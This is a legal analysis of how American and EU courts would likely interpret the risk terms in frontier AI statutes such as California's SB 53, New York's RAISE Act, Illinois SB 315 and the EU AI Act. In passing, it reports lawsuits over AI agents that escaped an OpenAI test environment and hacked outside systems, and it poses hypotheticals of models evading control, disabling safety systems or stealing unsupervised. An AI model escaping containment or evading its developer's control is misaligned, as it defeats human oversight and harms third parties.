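# How courts would likely read vague risk terms in AI statutes

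## The laws and the risk terms in them

AI safety statutes aim to prevent very large-scale accidents and misuse by placing duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such statutes. The main duties in each law depend on a short risk term, which is "catastrophic risk" in the three American laws and "systemic risk" in the European one. A developer has to assess and manage that risk and report serious incidents. If the developer and the authorities disagree about whether the term covers a model or an event, a judge may have to decide.

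Most of these phrases are defined terms, meaning that the law itself states what they mean wherever it uses them. A definition narrows the room for dispute, but its own wording can still be disputed. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes an exact number, more than 50 people, but it also uses terms like "material", "serious injury" and "meaningful human oversight", which the statute doesn't define.

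### Vague, ambiguous and general words

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. A man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half is not, but competent speakers hesitate over a man of 1.78 metres, and measuring him again will not help them. People often call any unclear word vague, including words that are ambiguous or merely general. An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings, and readers must use the context to choose one. "Bank", for example, can mean a lender or the side of a river. A merely general word covers many different things and leaves no doubt about any of them. "Sibling" does not specify sex or age, but a younger sister and an older brother are both clearly siblings.

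California's statute contains general, vague and ambiguous language. "Property" is general because it covers both tangible and intangible property. "Serious injury" is vague because a lost leg qualifies and a bruise does not, but a broken wrist might or might not. The risk definition is ambiguous. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of property damage, "arising from a single incident" in which a model does certain listed things. That phrase could modify only the property damage, or the deaths and injuries as well. The broader reading is much more likely, because otherwise the list of dangerous conduct would not apply to deaths or injuries.

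Judges treat ambiguous, vague and general terms differently. If a term is ambiguous, the judge picks one of its meanings, using the context and canons of construction (presumptions that courts use to infer what a legal text means). If it is vague, the judge decides where its limits lie, and in extreme cases an American court may refuse to enforce the law at all. If it is general, the judge applies it to everything it covers, even things that no legislator had in mind.

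### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

The older American term is "critical harm". It appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, which defined it as a list of mass-casualty and heavy-damage events plus a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. Under the June 2024 draft, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), a developer could not use a model commercially or release it to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable critical harm. The state's Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, deletion of the model, or a penalty of up to 10 percent of the development cost, rising to 30 percent for later violations. The drafters evidently expected juries to struggle with the terms, because the bill required a new state agency to propose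 model jury instructions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York then used the same term. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers would amend it the following year. As first signed, the Act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, and it prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendment of 27 March 2026 removed the prohibition and replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", whose definition the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes as copied from California. The amendment also removed the Act's audit requirement and whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million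 for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

That amendment was based on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the largest frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

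The newer term helps decide a different question from the older one. Under SB 1047, or the RAISE Act as first signed, a judge would have had to decide whether a company could lawfully release a model. The present laws instead require the judge to decide whether the company published and reported what the law requires and told the truth. Because the definition matters less in any single case, a court may feel freer to read it broadly.

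SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" twice, once for its main duties and once for its whistleblower rules. The first definition covers only "frontier models", while the second covers "foundation models" in general. The Act also requires California's Department of Technology to review each year the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers, but not the risk terms. New York's law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so that office could add detail before any judge sees a case.

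Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act also uses the term "catastrophic risk", which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) summarises as mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model's escape from its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the duties to keep a risk framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

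The three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The first ruling in any of these states is therefore important to the other two. A California decision would not bind a court in New York or Illinois, but a judge there interpreting nearly identical wording would probably start from it.

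"Systemic risk" comes from the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which uses it for large-scale harm to the EU's market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. The definition sets no number of deaths or dollars. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to qualify once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026.

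The position on 5 December 2026 was therefore as follows.

| Term | Law | Status | Who enforces or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical harm | California SB 1047 | History: vetoed September 2024 | Attorney General, as proposed |
| Critical harm | RAISE Act as first signed | History: replaced March 2026 | New York Attorney General |
| Catastrophic risk | California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General for penalties; employees for retaliation |
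| Catastrophic risk | RAISE Act as amended | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General, with oversight by the Department of Financial Services |
| Catastrophic risk | Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check compliance yearly |
| Systemic risk | EU AI Act | In force | European Commission |

"Autonomy" and "loss of control" do not have their own rows because they are parts of these laws' definitions. SB 53, for instance, counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but does not define "loss of control".

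### How a risk term reaches an American judge

The most direct route to court is a civil penalty action. In California, only the Attorney General can bring one under SB 53, only against a large frontier developer (one whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year), and for no more than $1 million per violation. The risk term would usually come up in the company's defence. For example, a developer accused of failing to report harm from a catastrophic risk would answer that the event fell outside the definition, and the court would have to interpret the definition. A charge of making false statements about catastrophic risk raises the same question less directly, because the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

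An employee's lawsuit could bring the term "catastrophic risk" before a court sooner. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue if they suffer retaliation for warning the authorities or a manager of a danger from a catastrophic risk. Once the employee proves that the warning contributed to the retaliation, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger existed, so a court could decide the case without ruling on whether the risk was in fact catastrophic. Its decision would then address only the outer limit of what a well-informed employee could reasonably take the term to cover.

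A company that faces a credible threat of enforcement can also ask a federal judge to block a state law as unconstitutional before anyone accuses it of a violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law may survive one such challenge more easily than California's because it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. If the company argued that a risk term is too vague, the judge would have to interpret the term without an actual incident to apply it to.

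Private parties have a less obvious route to court through California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates another statute. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that the other statute need not give private parties a right to sue. The plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can obtain an injunction or restitution but no damages. A company would object that SB 53 reserves enforcement to the Attorney General, but a private plaintiff who asked only for an injunction would have the stronger argument, because the reservation covers civil penalties and the Act elsewhere preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

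On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law in San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by describing a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. The groups want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems at the date of filing, and to stop AI systems from autonomously running research towards such models, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They claim as their own loss the resources they diverted from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in *California Medical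 Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the groups have a reasonable chance of showing the loss they need in order to sue.

It is much less certain that the lawsuit will produce a reading of a risk term. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. That wording is close to SB 53's. But according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the alleged wrong is endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Those are the elements of a public nuisance, a much older body of law, and a judge could decide the whole case on them. The companies could still raise SB 53 in their defence, arguing that the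 legislature chose to regulate catastrophic risk through disclosure and so permitted the development itself. California courts bar unfair-competition claims against conduct that a statute actually permits, but a statute's failure to prohibit the conduct is not enough, and SB 53 contains no permission to develop dangerous models.

The complaint also shows how quickly people begin to use a statutory phrase more loosely. The groups apply "loss of control" to events in which models acted without human intervention, whether or not anybody was hurt. Attorney General Rob Bonta likewise warns of a future "loss-of-control event" in California's own suit against OpenAI, filed the same month (quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

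### How "systemic risk" reaches the European courts

In the EU, the Commission acts first and the courts review its decisions. The Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk, reject a company's argument that its model poses no such risk despite crossing the computing threshold, and fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company then has two months to bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The General Court hears the case, and its judgment can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can annul a fine or replace it with an amount of their own.

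The term can also come up in a national court. For example, a business that built its product on a general-purpose model might sue the model's provider for breach of contract, and the outcome might depend on whether the provider had met its duties on systemic risk. The judge can then ask the Court of Justice to interpret the term under Article 267 of the same treaty, and a court of last instance generally must. The national court then applies that interpretation to the facts. This route is slower, and since the Commission alone supervises these duties, an annulment action will probably come first. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, notes that the Commission's AI Office has already sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, though legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents.

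### No reported ruling so far

As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted "critical harm", "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" or "loss of control" as a term of an AI statute. Courts had had little opportunity to do so, since SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months. Bot Mutiny found no reported ruling in the advocacy groups' suit as of 13 November.

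In the meantime, courts are hearing AI safety cases under older law. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law. In San Francisco, a judge is handling twelve coordinated claims that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. These claims rest on traditional product liability, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A judge can decide such claims without interpreting an AI statute.

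## How American courts read a term that a statute defines

No court has ruled on any of these terms, so a prediction has to start from how American judges read defined terms in general. They begin with the statutory definition and give its words their ordinary meaning unless a technical meaning fits better. Mouritsen (2017), in *Corpus Linguistics in Legal Interpretation*, quotes the legal scholar William Eskridge's version of this rule: "interpreters should follow the ordinary meaning of the statutory definition". If the meaning is still in doubt, judges look at the rest of the act, then at its purpose and history. They usually turn last to presumptions, such as the presumption that a legislature did not mean to create a constitutional problem.

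Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights (the numbers produced in training that make the model work) and use the copy to steal $40 million from a bank. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody was hurt, so the judge can rely on the definition alone to decide that the developer didn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. But if a bank clerk had a fatal heart attack on discovering the loss, the judge would have to decide whether the theft "resulted in" the death. The phrase's ordinary meaning doesn't settle that, so the judge would compare it with "causing" and "materially contribute", which the Act uses nearby, and consider what a state emergency office needs to know about.

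### Where California and New York differ from the federal courts

Courts differ mainly in how readily their judges use legislative history, meaning committee reports, earlier drafts and similar records. Some federal judges consult a committee report to confirm what the text already suggests, and others will not rely on one at all.

California judges treat clear wording as decisive in principle, but the California Supreme Court held in *Lungren v. Deukmejian* (1988) that a judge may check whether the literal meaning fits the statute's purpose. If the wording supports more than one reasonable reading, judges routinely consult the analyses that legislative staff write for committee hearings. If those analyses do not settle the matter, judges weigh the practical consequences of each reading.

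New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, went further in *Riley v. County of Broome* (2000), saying that judges should not ignore legislative history even when the words are clear. A New York judge reading the RAISE Act would therefore probably look at the sponsor's and Governor's memoranda from the start and learn from them why lawmakers replaced "critical harm" with California's term.

A federal judge who hears a challenge to a state law tries to read the law as that state's highest court would, so a company cannot avoid the state's methods of reading statutes by suing in federal court.

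### The definition controls

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns data centres, lost his job soon after he told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Most people would call Somers a whistleblower, but the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he had told only his managers.

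All nine Supreme Court justices ruled against Somers in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts must follow an explicit definition even if it differs from the term's ordinary meaning. She compared the whistleblower provision with another part of Dodd-Frank, which protects employees in consumer finance who complain only to their employer. Congress had required a report to the government in only one of the two provisions, and the Court presumed that the difference was intentional. Ginsburg also cited a Senate report to show that Congress wanted people to "tell the SEC". Three justices agreed with the result but did not join her use of the Senate report.

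Somers and the federal government relied on two cases in which the Court had refused to apply a statutory definition. In *Lawson v. Suwannee Fruit* (1949), a worker already blind in one eye lost the other on the job. The statute defined "disability" as the result of a work injury, but his earlier blindness had nothing to do with work. Reading the definition strictly would have defeated the purpose of a fund for people who suffer a second injury. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), applying a broad definition of "air pollutant" would have extended a permit system designed for large factories to huge numbers of small buildings.

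The Supreme Court answered that Dodd-Frank still worked under the definition. For example, the statute protected an employee who reported to both the SEC and a supervisor, even if the employer knew only about the report to the supervisor. About 80 percent of those who received SEC awards in 2016 had first complained internally, so such employees were not rare. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, read the decision the same way and noted that the earlier exceptions involved results that conflicted with the statutory scheme.

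A litigant will seldom meet that standard under an AI statute. California's definition requires a risk to more than 50 people, and a court would almost certainly apply that number as written, even if a model caused 45 deaths and most people would call the event catastrophic.

### When the defined term narrows its own definition

The choice of defined term can still matter, because judges sometimes use its ordinary meaning to limit a broad or unclear definition. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the government tried to deport a man who had injured two people while driving drunk, on the ground that he had committed a "crime of violence". The statute defined that term partly as an offence involving the "use" of physical force against a person or property. A unanimous Court held that accidental or negligent conduct did not qualify, noting that the term being defined was "crime of violence", which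 does not naturally describe drunk driving.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court also used the term being defined to interpret its definition. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for a "violent felony", which it defined by reference to "physical force". The Court held that, because the phrase was part of a definition of "violent felony", it meant force capable of causing pain or injury. A battery conviction that required only an unwanted touch therefore did not count, even though any touch involves force in the physics sense.

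The Supreme Court took this method much further in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

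The statute implemented an international treaty against chemical weapons. Its definition covered any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless a person had it for a peaceful purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, nevertheless concluded that the statute did not cover what Bond did. His argument has five steps:

1. Congress writes laws against certain background assumptions. One of them is that it leaves ordinary local crime to the states unless it clearly provides otherwise.
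2. Judges can use that assumption to resolve an ambiguity in a federal statute.
3. This statute is ambiguous. Its definition reaches improbably far for something called a "chemical weapon", the broad reading has very serious consequences, and a treaty about warfare and terrorism gave no reason to adopt it.
4. When a definition and the ordinary meaning of the defined term diverge, a judge may consider the ordinary meaning. Nobody would ordinarily describe Bond's revenge as the use of a chemical weapon.
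5. A broad general definition is not a clear statement that Congress meant to punish local assaults, and the statute contains no other such statement.

Roberts pointed out that, under the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct, and he agreed that she should win only because he thought it unconstitutional as applied to her. He attacked the third step as backwards reasoning, in which the majority called a clear text ambiguous because it disliked the consequences. He also rejected the fourth. A judge may use the defined term to choose between meanings of an unclear word in the definition, he wrote, just as a reader who finds "draft" in a definition of "breeze" knows that it has nothing to do with beer or conscription. Scalia's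 own opinion in *Johnson* did this because the statute there left "physical force" undefined, but Bond's statute had no such gap. He suggested that Congress would now have to state in its definitions that it meant what they said.

A post on Marquette Law School's faculty blog described Scalia's reading as persuasive. The law professor Michael Dorf sided with the majority on the third step in *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (Dorf on Law, 2014). People interpret instructions in light of their consequences. If parents tell a babysitter to give the children anything they ask for, the babysitter will hesitate when a child asks for whisky, even though "anything" is clear. But the babysitter is a weak model for a court, because parents can correct a mistake the same evening, while a legislature may take years.

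Scalia seems right about the text, but much of the method survives his objection. All nine justices in *Bond* accepted that the defined term can help clarify an unclear word inside its definition. They disagreed about whether it can limit clear words. The majority described the case as unusual and relied on an "exceptional convergence of factors". Four years later Ginsburg, who had joined that majority, wrote the opinion that held Paul Somers to the statutory definition.

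### What the word "catastrophic" could do

A developer in an SB 53 case would probably cite *Bond* to argue that the court should exclude anything people would not call a catastrophe, but the argument would be weaker than Bond's. Bond benefited from a presumption about the division of power between Congress and the states, which does not apply when a California court reads a California law. She also faced prison, while SB 53 carries only civil penalties. And California's definition already requires very large harm, so it is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the term it defines than the definition of "chemical weapon" was.

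The word "catastrophic" would matter most where the definition contains a vague word that the statute leaves undefined. Suppose a model evades its developer's control and shuts down the safety system in a warehouse, and 51 workers each break a wrist. As in *Johnson*, the court could reason that a "serious injury" in a definition of catastrophic risk must mean something graver than a clean fracture. The developer would have a good argument, but the outcome would be uncertain because the number of victims may already be what makes the risk "catastrophic".

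A theft of $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency by a model that no human was supervising is an easier case. The definition expressly includes theft, and the California Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible". Its findings also list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks. A court would very probably hold that a foreseeable and material risk of such a theft is a catastrophic risk, even though some people would call the theft a huge crime but not a catastrophe.

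### The canons most likely to matter

Canons of construction are presumptions that other evidence can defeat, and they often conflict. In 1950, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn published a list that paired each canon with an opposing one. Four canons are especially likely to come up in an AI case.

Under the first, a word takes some of its meaning from the words around it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), an officer found undersized fish on a fishing boat and told the fisherman to keep them separate until he returned to port. The fisherman had his crew throw them overboard instead. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". A majority of the justices held that a fish was not a tangible object in that sense, and four of them relied on the words "record" and "document" to limit the phrase to things that store information. SB 53's definition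 of catastrophic risk lists "evading the control" of a developer or user alongside expert help on weapons of mass destruction and unsupervised crimes such as murder. A developer could argue that evasion must therefore mean something comparably serious, and not a model's failure to stop when a user tells it to. The argument is reasonable but not especially strong, because the definition separately requires mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which already excludes trivial evasions.

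Under a second canon, courts read a general phrase at the end of a list of particular things to cover only things of the same kind. This canon would have mattered for the catch-all at the end of SB 1047's list of critical harms. SB 53's list is closed and has no such phrase, so a court could not add a fourth kind of conduct, however dangerous.

Judges also try to give every word some effect. Scalia used this canon in *Bond* to reject an argument that "peaceful" purposes meant any purpose unlike warfare. The statute had a separate exception for pepper spray, which would have been unnecessary if every non-warlike use were already lawful. Under the same canon, "loss" in SB 53's phrase "damage to, or loss of, property" has to add something to "damage". It naturally covers theft, which can leave the property undamaged.

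The last of the four is the presumption that different words in one statute mean different things. SB 53 uses "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk and "bodily injury" in its definition of a critical safety incident. A court would probably conclude that bodily injury includes lesser harm. If so, a single broken wrist after a loss of control would require a report to the state, even though 51 broken wrists might not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. But the Act also uses a third phrase, "serious physical injury", in its rule on emergency warnings. Applied strictly, the presumption would imply that plain "serious injury" includes psychological harm. The presumption depends on careful drafting, and the drafters probably did not choose the three phrases with that much care.

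### Two definitions of "critical safety incident"

SB 53 is a good test of that last canon because it defines "critical safety incident" twice. Frontier developers must report incidents that meet the definition in the Business and Professions Code. The whistleblower rules use the other definition, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, and protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed an earlier version of the bill that worded the definition differently from both.

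| Text | When stolen or altered weights count | When loss of control counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 bill | Always, even without harm | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property |
| Business and Professions Code, as enacted | If death or bodily injury results | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Labor Code, as enacted | If death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property results | If it causes death or bodily injury |

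The $40 million bank theft is therefore a critical safety incident under the Labor Code and not under the Business and Professions Code.

The legislature could sensibly have intended the difference. A reporting duty creates work for developers and exposes large ones to penalties, so the legislature might limit it to cases in which somebody is hurt. Protecting a few more employees burdens developers much less. The drafters also clearly adapted the Labor Code version to its purpose, since it refers throughout to foundation models, a broader class than frontier models. And they could have imported the other definition of "critical safety incident" by cross-reference, as they did for "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". *Digital Realty* also supports this reading, because the Supreme Court treated a difference between two whistleblower provisions in one act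 as intentional.

Still, there is considerable evidence of a drafting error. If the legislature wanted the Labor Code to cover property loss, it is hard to see why it included such loss for stolen weights but not for loss of control, two lines below. The two codes also differ in wording that cannot affect their meaning, such as "if the conduct had been committed by a human" in one and "if committed by a human" in the other. These differences suggest that someone edited two copies separately. An intermediate draft may have mentioned property in all four places, and an editor removing it may have missed one.

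The drafters were also in a hurry. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing on 11 September 2025 that the bill had changed substantially on the Assembly floor since July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The staff analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), noted that the amendments were printed only late the week before and that they reduced some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". It set out only the definition that requires death or bodily injury and did not mention that the one in the Labor Code was different. Members who relied on the analysis would not have known that they were voting for two definitions.

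On this evidence, a drafting error is somewhat more likely than a deliberate choice, but a California court would still probably apply both definitions as written. Under state law, judges must not omit words that the legislature has inserted, and they correct drafting errors only when the error is plain and the literal result is very hard to accept. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the California Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in the state's test for insanity because the literal wording would have taken the defence away from people who had long been entitled to it. Protecting a few more employees would have no comparable consequence. California courts also tend to read employment laws in favour of workers.

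The difference between the two definitions will rarely decide a case. An engineer who guards model weights manages the risk that thieves will use them to hurt people, and so qualifies under either definition. The extra words would help someone with a narrower job, such as an analyst who estimates only the financial cost of a leak. But the analyst would still have to warn of a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act.

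A related gap could cause more trouble, because the Labor Code definitions do not exclude a fall in the value of equity. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, such a fall does not count as property damage or loss "for the purposes of this chapter", but that means the chapter in the Business and Professions Code. An employee might therefore argue that a billion-dollar fall in a company's share price is enough for a catastrophic risk under the whistleblower rules. The canon against surplus words gives this argument some support, because the exclusion would be unnecessary if share losses never counted. But a court could answer that the legislature added the exclusion only to remove doubt. The employee would still need to show a danger to health or safety.

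### How much an agency's reading counts

An agency may publish its own reading of a risk term before any judge does. The weight of that reading depends on which government the agency belongs to and what powers the legislature gave it.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court held that federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when a federal agency administers it. The decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted the agency's reasonable reading if the statute was ambiguous. Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, especially if it is careful and consistent. If Congress has given the agency discretion to fill in a term, the judge checks that the agency stayed within its authority and acted reasonably.

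In Somers's case, the SEC first proposed a rule that followed the statutory definition of "whistleblower", then adopted one that protected people who had never contacted the SEC. The federal appeals court deferred to the final rule under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court refused to defer because it thought Congress had already answered the question. Since *Loper Bright*, the appeals court could not defer under *Chevron* even if the statute were ambiguous.

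*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they read state laws. California courts follow *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), in which the California Supreme Court distinguished between an agency making law and an agency interpreting it. If the agency makes a rule using lawmaking power delegated by the legislature, a judge asks only whether the rule falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. If the agency is merely interpreting the statute, the judge decides what it means independently, but gives the agency's view more weight when the subject is technical or when senior officials have considered the question carefully and kept to the same answer.

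SB 53 doesn't delegate power over its risk terms to any California agency. It lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to designate federal reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover the risk terms and can produce only recommendations. Lawmakers deleted a proposal to let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. So if the Office of Emergency Services published guidance on what counts as loss of control, a judge would treat it as advice, though it could become quite persuasive after the Office had reviewed many incident reports. A view that the Attorney General first put forward in a lawsuit would carry little weight.

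The Office's power to designate federal standards could bring federal interpretations into California law. Once the Office designates a standard, a developer may choose to comply with it instead of California's reporting rules. A developer that does so violates the California Act if it fails to meet the federal standard. A judge would then have to interpret the federal wording, and would probably consider how the federal agency understood it.

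New York judges are likely to defer more to their regulator. If a question calls for specialised knowledge, they generally uphold an agency's reading unless it is irrational or unreasonable, but they decide for themselves if the question is purely what the legislature meant. The Court of Appeals drew this distinction in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980). The court has been especially deferential to the state's insurance regulator, now part of the Department of Financial Services. In *Medical Society v. Serio* (2003), it recognised the regulator's broad power to interpret and carry out legislative policy, unless a rule contradicts the clear words of a statute.

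Courts will likely treat the Department's new AI office similarly, though perhaps not at first. In the earlier cases, courts relied on the Department's long experience with insurance, and a developer would point out that it has no such experience with frontier models. A court would probably uphold a rule explaining when a risk is "material", but not one that lowered the threshold from 50 people to 20, because that would contradict the definition.

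## When a word takes its ordinary meaning and when a technical one

When an AI statute leaves a word such as "control" or "assault" undefined, a judge has to decide whether it takes its ordinary meaning or a technical one. The default is ordinary meaning, which is what the word conveys in context to a competent reader who is not a specialist. The exception is a term of art, a word with a special sense in a profession, an industry or the law. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes this rule as stated in a 2012 treatise by Justice Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner: words keep their everyday meanings "unless the context indicates that they bear a technical sense".

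The usual arguments for defaulting to ordinary meaning are that citizens can know in advance what the law requires, that judges have less room to impose their own views, and that voters can hold legislators responsible for the words they enacted. The default is also becoming more popular. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, searched six million American cases and found that citations of "ordinary meaning" had tripled in fifty years, while citations of legislative history had fallen to half their peak. Yet courts have no agreed definition of ordinary meaning. Mouritsen, in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, points out that any claim about it assumes some community of speakers, which judges often don't identify.

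### Tomatoes and night shifts

In 1886 John Nix's firm imported tomatoes into New York. The tariff put a 10 percent duty on vegetables and none on fruit. The customs collector, Edward Hedden, charged the duty, and Nix sued for a refund. At the trial the lawyers read dictionary definitions, and witnesses who had sold produce for thirty years testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in their trade.

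The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Hedden in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). It held that the tariff's words took their ordinary meaning because they had no special meaning in the trade. Botanists class the tomato as a fruit, but in common speech it is a vegetable because people eat it with the main part of dinner and not as dessert. The tariff governed importers, so the Court would have used a merchants' meaning if the witnesses had identified one, but it had no reason to use the botanists' meaning.

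In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Supreme Court instead gave a statutory phrase its technical meaning. Corning paid its night inspectors, traditionally men, more than its day inspectors, who were women. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work "under similar working conditions", and Corning argued that night work was a different working condition. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for a five-to-three majority, accepted that a layman might think so. But the phrase had a narrower meaning in industrial relations. Companies graded jobs with formal systems that scored physical surroundings and hazards under "working conditions", not the time of day.

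The evidence that Congress had adopted the narrower meaning was unusually good. The original bill did not mention working conditions. Employers complained at the hearings that it did not reflect how industry graded jobs, and Congress responded by adding the standard factors. A Corning representative was among the witnesses who had described those factors.

Courts have never set a formal test for terms of art, but these decisions imply one. A word is likely to take a technical meaning if the statute mainly governs people in a particular field, its subject is specialised, and people in that field use the word in a settled sense. The party arguing for the technical meaning has to show that the settled sense exists, and Nix lost because his own witnesses denied that it did.

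### Facebook's text messages

In 2014 Noah Duguid began receiving text messages warning him that someone had tried to log in to his Facebook account, though he had never had one. He could not stop the messages, so he sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls and texts from an "automatic telephone dialing system" and allows damages of up to $1,500 per violation.

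The Act defines such a system as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called, using" a generator of random or sequential numbers, and can also dial them. Facebook's system stored Duguid's number but did not use a number generator, so he could win only if the phrase after the comma modified "produce" and not "store".

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for eight of them, began with grammar. A modifier at the end of a list of parallel verbs normally applies to all of them, a presumption lawyers call the series-qualifier canon. If a teacher tells students not to "complete or check" homework using websites, nobody concludes that they must not complete homework at all. The comma also suggested that the phrase applied to both verbs.

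Duguid objected that nobody stores anything with a generator. He cited dictionaries and argued that in 1991 the technical meaning of "random number generator" concerned ways of producing numbers. Sotomayor conceded that Facebook's reading was odd in everyday speech but found it "less odd as a technical matter". By 1988 the patent office had issued patents for devices that used a random number generator to store numbers for later dialling. The technical evidence therefore served only to show that the grammatical reading described devices that existed.

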